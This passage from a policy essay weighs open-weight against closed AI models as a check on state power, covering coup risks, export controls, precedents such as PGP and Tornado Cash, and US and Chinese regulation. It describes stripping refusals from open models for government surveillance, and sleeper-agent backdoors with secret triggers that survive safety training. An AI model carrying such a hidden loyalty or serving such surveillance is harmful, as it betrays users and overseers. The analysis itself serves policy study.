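He therefore has about a two-in-three chance of getting his workforce, even though each developer is likely to refuse. In practice, their decisions affect one another. The other companies may give in if he ruins the first one that refuses, or keep refusing if their employees take its side, as some did with Anthropic. He can also try to compel a developer by law, but that takes time, may fail in court and reveals his plans to the public.

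If one developer does agree, its engineers have to make sure the model doesn't refuse the work. Some of them will know what the work is for, and any of them may talk to a journalist. But the president can now also weaken his opponents by declaring them a security risk and ordering every domestic developer to drop them as customers. An opposition party that used AI to plan its campaign, or a newspaper that used it to search leaked contracts, would have to do that work by hand again.

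Now suppose good open models exist. The president doesn't need a developer's permission to use one. A few dozen engineers can download it, remove its refusals, connect it to the government's databases and run it in a state data centre. A model half a year behind the frontier is good enough, because reading messages doesn't require the most capable AI. The engineers, the officials who hold the tax records and the police who have to make the arrests may still object. They number far fewer than 280,000, but he would need most of them with a closed model too.

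However, he can no longer cut off his opponents' AI by giving an order to a company, because the newspaper and the party keep copies on their own machines. They can use it to search documents, look for spyware and prepare court cases, but they still can't see his databases, and he has far more chips.

Whether the public is better off with open or closed models depends mainly on whether any capable developer would serve the president. If one would, open models are better for the public, because closed ones give him the workforce and also the means to cut off his opponents. If all of them would refuse and the courts would protect them, open models give him a workforce he could not otherwise get. In the American dispute, one developer refused and others signed, and the courts protected the developer that refused under one law but not under another. This suggests that in the United States the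 developers' veto is worth having but fairly weak.

A developer's refusal may restrain a government more in a country that has no leading developer of its own. Such a government can't use local law to force an American or Chinese company to retrain its model, and the company loses little revenue by refusing a small customer. Open weights therefore help an authoritarian government in a small country more than one that already has developers to pressure. The exception is a government with a powerful foreign ally that is willing to supply the closed model.

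### Open models and the three routes to a coup

Open models make it easier for a leader to build an AI workforce loyal only to him. Davidson and colleagues want developers to write and enforce rules against misuse, which presumably include training the AI to refuse to help with a coup. A government can train such refusals out of an open model. The harm this does depends on whether developers would have refused, and on whether anyone inside the government checks which models it runs. A legislature could, for example, make every agency register the fingerprints of its models and let independent auditors test them. A president who controlled the agencies might ignore such a law, but he would be acting illegally.

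Hidden loyalties are the hardest case to judge. Open weights let outsiders test for them, and a government can compare models from several developers, but a secret trigger can defeat such tests. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. The usual safety training did not remove this behaviour. An agency that fine-tunes an open model therefore can't be sure of removing a loyalty it doesn't know about.

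A loyalty hidden in a popular open model could also spread to thousands of altered versions, including some used by ministries and armies. Anyone can also plant a hidden loyalty in a copy of a model and offer that copy for download under an innocent name. Open weights probably help a little on balance, but only if capable people test the models. Also publishing the training data and code, as the makers of Switzerland's Apertus did, would help much more.

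Open models do most to prevent exclusive access, as long as they stay close to the best closed models. At present the best closed model can do tasks about twice as long as the best open one can, which would give a plotter an advantage but not an overwhelming one. Davidson and colleagues worry that AI will speed up AI research inside one company. If the length of tasks its models could do doubled every month instead of every four months, the same four-month lag would leave them able to do tasks 16 times as long as open models could. The company could be even further ahead if it kept its newest models secret.

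Open models therefore help least when this danger arrives suddenly, which is also the worst case. They help more when a government or company tries over several years to reserve good AI for its friends. They could also give a disgruntled colonel some of the planning and hacking skills that only heads of state would otherwise have, although he would still need soldiers, which open models cannot yet provide.

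### Whether other institutions could keep up

Defenders of openness can argue that open models help a president but also help everyone who is supposed to restrain him. A parliamentary committee could use AI to go through a ministry's spending line by line. A judge could have an expert test the system that put someone on a watch list. Opposition parties and newspapers could use AI to read in a day the documents a ministry had published but hoped nobody would read.

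Davidson and colleagues recommend something similar but narrower. They want AI projects to share their most advanced systems with several parties, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. This could give a legislature better AI than any open model without also giving it to criminals. But the person who decides who gets access may be the one the legislature is supposed to restrain.

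In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's purchasing agency, to supply Claude to Congress and the courts as well as to civilian agencies. The GSA answers to the president. When Trump ordered the break with Anthropic six months later, the GSA immediately suspended all of Anthropic's models on the AI platform it runs for federal agencies. A legislature that gets its AI through an executive agency can lose access because of a dispute unrelated to legislation.

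An open model on the parliament's own server would be a useful backup, because no president could have it switched off by calling a company. One server would probably be enough for a committee investigating a single ministry.

However, better AI would not give the committee documents that the ministry refuses to hand over. In the Anthropic case, Lin relied on emails and memos that a court had ordered the government to produce, and she could have understood them without any AI. Wide access helps institutions that can still demand information and expect officials to obey their rulings. If a president has already replaced those officials with AI that obeys only him, a parliament with an excellent model may be able to prove that he is breaking the law but have nobody to stop him.

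## Whether governments can stop open models from spreading

Hammond expects governments that feel threatened by open models to try to stop them from spreading. Their chances depend mostly on whether they act before a model is released. Until then, the weights are on a few computers belonging to a company that can be located and fined. A day after release, there may be thousands of copies in dozens of countries, and nobody has a list of them.

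### Where a government can act

The best place for a government to start is with the developer. It can forbid a release, require safety tests first, or apply informal pressure. These measures work only on developers within the government's reach, and a leak can undo them. In February 2023, Meta offered the first Llama to researchers who applied for it. About a week later, someone posted the weights as a torrent, which people download from one another's computers instead of a central site. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating, and within weeks hobbyists were running the model on laptops with llama.cpp.

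After a model is released, a government can try to get the websites that host it to remove it. Hugging Face, the main one, is an American company and would have to obey an American court order. Many people would give up looking for a model if it disappeared from there. But Alibaba runs a similar site, ModelScope, in China, and anyone who already has the files can pass them on. The compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes about three hours to download over a one-gigabit connection and fits on a single hard disk.

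A government has more control through cloud companies, because many people who use large open models pay somebody else to run them. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, by mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. An order to OpenRouter and other American hosts could cut off most of those customers within a day, but it wouldn't affect people who run the models on their own servers.

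Chip controls work more slowly. They affect who can train the next model and who can run thousands of copies of the current one, but they don't stop people from running a small model on an ordinary laptop.

Users are the hardest to control. A government can easily forbid its own staff and contractors to use a model, but it would struggle to enforce a ban on private citizens. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology, and lawyers pointed out that someone who downloaded DeepSeek's model could face up to 20 years in prison. To enforce such a law against individuals, the police would have to search their disks, where an encrypted copy of a model looks like any other encrypted file. Most companies would obey anyway because they have lawyers and auditors, but fraudsters would not.

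Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but thinks export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". Chips and cloud companies are the obvious candidates, since someone who has copied a large model's weights still needs one or the other to run it.

### PGP and Bernstein

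In the 1990s, the American government tried to stop free software from spreading. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, finished Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. It let anyone with a home computer encrypt email using the public-key method in which May had placed his hopes. Zimmermann rushed to finish it because the Senate was considering a bill that urged communications companies to ensure the government could read their customers' messages. He gave the program away, friends put it on the internet in June, and it soon reached other countries.

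American law classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it without a licence was a crime. In early 1993 customs investigators questioned Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP. Prosecutors considered charging him for about three years, then closed the case in January 1996 without charges or an explanation. By then people all over the world were using PGP. MIT Press had also printed the source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover books. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the pages of a later version and rebuilt the program from them.

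Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department for permission to publish a short encryption program he had written, called Snuffle, and a paper explaining it. The department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued in the case now known as *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. A federal judge ruled for him, and in May 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed with her. They found that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers source code because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another. They also found that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, because officials could block publication with no firm deadline for a decision and no prompt review by a court.

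The appeals court soon cancelled this ruling by agreeing to rehear the case with more judges, and the government changed its rules before the rehearing took place. The two judges had also stressed that they weren't ruling on all software, yet people often cite their decision as proof that code is speech in American law. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

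Under the rules of January 2000, anyone could post encryption source code on the internet if they emailed the US government its location. American software companies had lobbied for the change because they were losing foreign customers to rivals who could sell strong encryption. The government's fear of losing in court probably contributed to the change too.

The old export rules had nevertheless kept encryption weak in ordinary products sold abroad for most of the decade. Netscape's web browser, for example, had a foreign version with keys of only 40 bits, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one of these keys in eight days with about 120 workstations. Most people abroad used whatever encryption came with the browser. The controls failed against the determined minority they were supposed to stop, who cared enough about privacy to get PGP.

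### Tornado Cash

Anyone can see every payment on the Ethereum network. Tornado Cash, a set of programs that three developers put on the network in 2019, hides the link between sender and recipient. Many people deposit the same amount, such as 1 ether, and can later withdraw it to a new address by proving mathematically that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which one. In May 2020 the developers permanently gave up their power to change or stop the core programs.

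On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, making it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including over $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. The $7 billion was roughly all the money that had ever passed through Tornado Cash, and outside analysts could link only part of it to crime.

GitHub removed the code and suspended the developers' accounts. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, reposted a copy, and in September the Treasury confirmed that Americans could publish and discuss the code. The programs never stopped running on the thousands of computers that make up the Ethereum network. Deposits fell sharply, but some hackers kept using the programs.

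Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury with money from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled in their favour on 26 November 2024. The Treasury had relied on a law that lets the president block foreigners' property. The judges found that the law did not cover a program that nobody can change, remove or keep others from using, because nobody can own such a program. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025.

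Governments had more success against the developers than against their code. Dutch police arrested one of them, Alexey Pertsev, two days after the sanctions, and in May 2024 a court sentenced him to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. He appealed. American prosecutors charged another, Roman Storm, in 2023. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. He faced up to five years in prison and a possible second trial. In September he asked the judge to overturn the conviction.

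Shortly after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said that merely writing code without ill intent was not a crime. The prosecutors had stressed that Storm also ran a website and profited from it. This distinction may reassure people who only publish software, but most people who build something useful also want to run it and earn money from it.

Governments are much better at frightening programmers than at erasing code that has already been published. The sanctions did not remove the code, and anyone can still copy it. But a programmer considering writing a similar program now has to think about what happened to Pertsev and Storm.

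### Why new models are easier to stop

Deterring developers matters more for AI than it did for encryption. Zimmermann wrote PGP largely by himself, and if prosecutors had frightened him off, another programmer could have done the same work. A leading AI model costs billions of dollars to develop. Perhaps a dozen organisations can make one, and they all have staff, investors and data centres that a government can find.

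Old encryption programs also stay useful for much longer. A message that someone encrypted well in the 1990s may still be unreadable today, while an AI model falls behind within months. Suppose that governments stopped all new open releases now, when the best open models are four months behind, and that the length of task closed models can do went on doubling every four months. A year later the open models would be 16 months behind, and closed ones could do tasks

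2^(16/4) = 16

times as long, compared with twice as long today.

That would help a government defend its networks against attackers who use open models, provided it could get the newest closed ones. It would help much less against evasion, because an old model is often good enough for that.

The comparison with Tornado Cash also makes the legal position of open-model developers look stronger than it is. The judges found that Tornado Cash's core programs had no owner because nobody could change or stop them. Moonshot claims rights in Kimi and requires large hosts to make an agreement with it, so a judge would more easily decide who owns Kimi.

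### What Washington has done

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, American officials preferred to discourage its use through regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings rather than a sweeping ban, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by Axios. Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation.

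In 2025, the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* describes this as a way to block Americans' access to the laboratories' technology. A listing seems unlikely to block access to open weights, because the list mainly restricts what people may send to a company, not what they may download from it. Listing Moonshot, for example, would still deter American companies from signing contracts with it, and cautious lawyers might tell their clients to avoid its free models as well.

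Cheung and Wang (2026) say in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights, and that Beijing is taking advantage of this. The Biden administration left the gap on purpose. Its January 2025 rule put export controls on the weights of some closed models but broadly exempted published ones, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. So in June 2026 Washington could switch off two of Anthropic's closed models with a letter, but it had no comparable way to switch off a Chinese open model.

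In November the administration repealed the January 2025 rule, which it had already said it wouldn't enforce, and adopted a new one on chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), anyone supplying certain advanced chips to a data centre, in any country, needs a licence if they know the centre will rent more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The rule can also apply to chips already installed, so a data centre that bought them years ago for something else needs permission if it starts renting more than that amount of their power to a Chinese company.

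The limit is roughly equal to 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. That is enough for about 40 eight-chip servers, each able to hold a compressed Kimi K3.1 Pro, but far too few to train its successor in a reasonable time. The rule therefore makes it harder for Chinese companies to develop new models, but lets everybody else run the ones they have published. If it succeeds, it will reduce the supply of open models more than a ban on downloading them would. China's foreign ministry promised a response, saying the measure broke understandings between the two countries.

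A government that banned Chinese models would also have to define which models are Chinese. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) examines what such a ban would look like and whether anyone could carry it out. About 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Alibaba's Qwen. A ban on Qwen alone would miss an American start-up's renamed version, while a ban on every derivative would require officials to trace the origins of thousands of models whose makers may not have recorded what they were based on. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model is even harder to classify, because a Chinese company made it by training an American one.

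### Whether weights are speech

An American law against publishing weights would be challenged in court, and the first dispute would be whether weights are speech. Alan Rozenshtein argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that they generally aren't. He says people use source code to express ideas to one another, but weights function mainly as instructions to a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

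This fits the reasoning in *Bernstein* fairly well. A cryptographer could read Snuffle and learn how it worked, but nobody can learn much by reading 2.8 trillion numbers.

An article in Lawfare, a website about law and national security, takes the opposite view, arguing that language models are models of human expression and so have a claim to protection as "pure speech". The government would then have to show that it has a compelling reason for a restriction and has drawn it as narrowly as it can, a test called strict scrutiny. The argument seems strongest for what a model writes and what people read. It is less convincing for weights that run an agent, which may sort files or break into a server without writing anything for a person.

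In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but advises governments to build free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. The *Bernstein* judges had listed such protections, saying that officials should have a short deadline, that a court should promptly review any refusal, and that the government should have to prove its case. Even if weights aren't speech, these rules would also protect the public from an official who wanted to block a model for political reasons.

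The First Amendment may also limit restrictions on Chinese models. Moonshot has no First Amendment rights in China, but its American users may have a right to receive what it publishes. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered communist propaganda from abroad only to people who asked for it. But in January 2025 the court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, mainly because the app collects so much data about Americans. A model downloaded to an American server need not send anything to China, so the government would have to rely on another danger, such as hidden flaws in the code the model writes, and produce evidence of it.

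The president's emergency powers may not extend to the models either. The law that the Treasury used against Tornado Cash does not allow him to block imports of informational materials such as books and films. Two federal judges relied on this exception in 2020 when they stopped Trump's first attempt to restrict TikTok. It is unclear whether the exception applies to a file of weights.

### What Beijing has done

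China can stop its companies from publishing weights much more easily, because it doesn't have to worry about losing in court, but it has so far chosen not to. On 17 July 2026, a day after Kimi K3 appeared, China's leader, Xi Jinping, said that countries should encourage open source, cooperation and sharing. Some people took this as a promise that the releases would continue. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that Xi turned next to the need for security and control, and concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance these with openness.

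Releasing models openly has been useful to China. Webster mentions the worldwide attention, the possible business for Chinese cloud companies, and the pressure on expensive American competitors. Chinese developers also lack the chips to serve every customer themselves, and customers who download a model supply their own.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end the releases, although Hammond thought that widely available AI would threaten the Chinese government more than the internet had. People in China have to verify their identity to get online and to use the large platforms, so anyone who used AI to organise a revolt would probably leave a trail. The models are also trained to observe some political limits, and the best ones need expensive hardware. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change the policy. Better-written pamphlets are of little use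 to dissidents who can't reach an audience, but that limit doesn't apply to foreign hackers using Chinese models.

By August, Cheung and Wang saw Beijing moving towards three levels of control. Companies would release basic models freely, submit the most advanced ones for a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

The commerce ministry's draft export rules of 16 October go some way in that direction. They would add 23 AI technologies to a list of exports that China bans or allows only with a licence. A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model met any one of three conditions, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026):

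- its training took at least 10^26 calculations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten on any of several measures, including performance, use and safety.

No Chinese model had reached the first threshold by late October. The largest training runs took about 2 × 10^25 calculations, a fifth of the limit. Only four models since mid-2024, including Kimi K3, had passed the second threshold of 2 trillion parameters, but several other developers were close enough that their next models might. A company could avoid it by designing a model with slightly fewer parameters. The third condition is the vaguest and gives officials the most freedom, because the draft doesn't name a ranking body and rankings often disagree.

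*技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, explains that the draft would also ban exports of models trained on what China calls "core data" and require licences for many trained on "important data". These rules would apply even if the data never left the country.

China's proposed export controls on AI technology would exempt models that are already public, and foreigners could still use Chinese AI through apps and websites. For new open-source projects, the ministry has promised automatic licences, which would allow an export once the company had registered it, according to *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* in the state newspaper Global Times. If officials keep that promise, developers will only have to register. But officials would learn from the registrations what is about to be released, and they could stop granting licences automatically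 whenever a model worried them.

The registration requirement took effect at once. It covers licensing a model's weights to users abroad, but it is less clear whether it covers posting them on a public website. ChinaTalk notes that the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be aimed at open-source releases. The official comment period ended on 15 November. Five days later, the list of technologies and the activities that companies must register were both still unsettled, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

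Releases have continued in the meantime. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, although its 2.8 trillion parameters are well above the proposed limit. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship, but may have done so to make money. The evidence so far supports Thorbecke's argument in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the supply but isn't doing so.

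### Countries that build on other people's models

Open weights only partly protect a country without a leading AI developer from foreign governments. Emmanuel Macron complained at the G7 summit in June that the United States could turn off AI for its allies overnight. Chinese weights seemed to be the alternative, since nobody can turn off a downloaded model, but the October draft showed that another government could still cut off the next one. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, discusses what this means for AI sovereignty, the attempt by governments to have AI that no foreign power controls.

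Fewer open releases would affect many national AI projects. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of them are language models, and 40 of those disclose how they were built. Seventeen teams started from scratch, 19 started from an existing open-weight model, and 4 did both. So 23 of the 40 depend at least partly on other developers publishing their weights.

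The figures don't show how many of those models came from China. A project can keep using the model it has, and a programme like Singapore's can switch developers as long as several countries publish good models. It would struggle to find new ones if Washington and Beijing both restricted open models, because few other places have the chips to make replacements.

Indian businesses that build on DeepSeek or Qwen may not know whether they will get later versions, or on what terms, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*.

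If only the United States or only China restricted open models, these users would probably switch to the other country's. An article in Just Security, another website about national security law, makes this argument against ending open releases in the United States. It argues that most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to train a leading model, so they will build on open ones from any country. If American developers stopped publishing theirs, China would supply more of the world's AI without having to slow down. The argument is persuasive as long as China keeps publishing its models, which the US government can't assume after October.

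### The case for limits and the case against

Supporters of limits point out that nobody can recall a released model or stop users from removing its safeguards (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). The developer of an open model also can't see who is using it to plan an attack (CNAS, 2024), while a company running a closed model has a chance to. Closed developers spend heavily to prevent the theft of their weights. If the theft of a dangerous model is a national security concern, it would be odd for governments to ignore its free publication.

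Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's 2025 plan for AI, makes an economic case against open weights. He calls them "inherently decelerationist" because investors will put less money into expensive models if rivals give similar ones away. He expects a world dominated by open weights to end with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. If he is right, open release would eventually make governments more important, because they would have to pay for models that nobody could profit from.

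Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value. It favours a mix of open and closed models, partly so that good defensive tools reach as many people as possible. Investment shows little sign yet of the collapse Ball fears, since investors were eager to buy Anthropic's shares in November despite Kimi. But open models haven't fully caught up, and Ball's worry is about what happens if they do.

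One argument against limiting open models is that the limits would threaten liberty. An article in Just Security argues that export controls would force developers of open models to check who their users are, which would end open access. The controls would do little about misuse inside the country. A small newspaper or an opposition party would have to identify itself before it could get a model, and a government could get a list of such users from the developers. Officials who decide which models are too dangerous would also have power over developers, even if they never refused a release.

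This drawback is serious, but more so for some limits than others. If a rule only requires tests before release, the government doesn't need a list of users, but enforcing a ban on owning certain models takes a great deal of surveillance.

Several proposals try to limit the danger without a ban. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* holds that the industry campaign of July 2026 was right to oppose bans but went too far if it sought to exempt open models from safety duties. The article argues that developers of both open and closed models should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. *Beyond the Binary* would let developers release a model more openly as they show that it is safe, and the article in Just Security calls for governments to judge each model separately. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* proposes licensing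 based partly on how American regulators certify aircraft and approve drugs in stages.

The tests are harder for an open model to pass. A closed model can pass by refusing to help with an attack, because its users can't easily change it, but an open model has to pass even after skilled people have tried to remove its refusals, as Gade and colleagues did with Llama 2. A developer could respond by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did, or by delaying release. A six-month delay would give banks and ministries time to repair their systems using the closed version before criminals could download the open one. It would also keep small users six months further behind, so people who value openness as a guard against concentrated control would be right to ask for a fixed end date.

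A more basic weakness of conditional release is that it depends on the main producing countries having similar rules. If the United States required a six-month delay and China didn't, attackers would use the Chinese models. China's draft at least gives its officials a way to review releases, and the ministry says it wants to prevent misuse by non-state actors, much the same reason that American supporters of limits give.

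### Alexander's forecast of a ban

Scott Alexander forecasts that governments will ban open models after one does serious harm. Governments have acted quickly against less harmful software. India, for example, had the messaging app Bitchat removed from Apple's store after it helped protesters find their friends.

But a government would first have to know that an open model was responsible. OpenAI could trace the Hugging Face incident to its own models because they had run on its systems. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on his own server leaves no such records with the developer, and investigators might never learn which model he used. Businesses that depend on open weights would also fight a ban, and many more depend on them now than used PGP in 1991. A ban on only the most capable new models seems more likely than a ban on all open models, especially if a few large companies could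 offer replacements.

Governments would almost certainly exempt themselves from a ban on open models. Armies and agencies could keep using and modifying theirs, while newspapers and opposition parties that obeyed the law gave theirs up. People who released models hoping to weaken governments would then have helped equip them.

A ban on open models passed in response to an attack would not get rid of the model used in the attack, because criminals and anyone else willing to break the law would keep their copies. It could still prevent worse attacks by stopping developers from publishing more capable models, but only if both the US and China enforced it.
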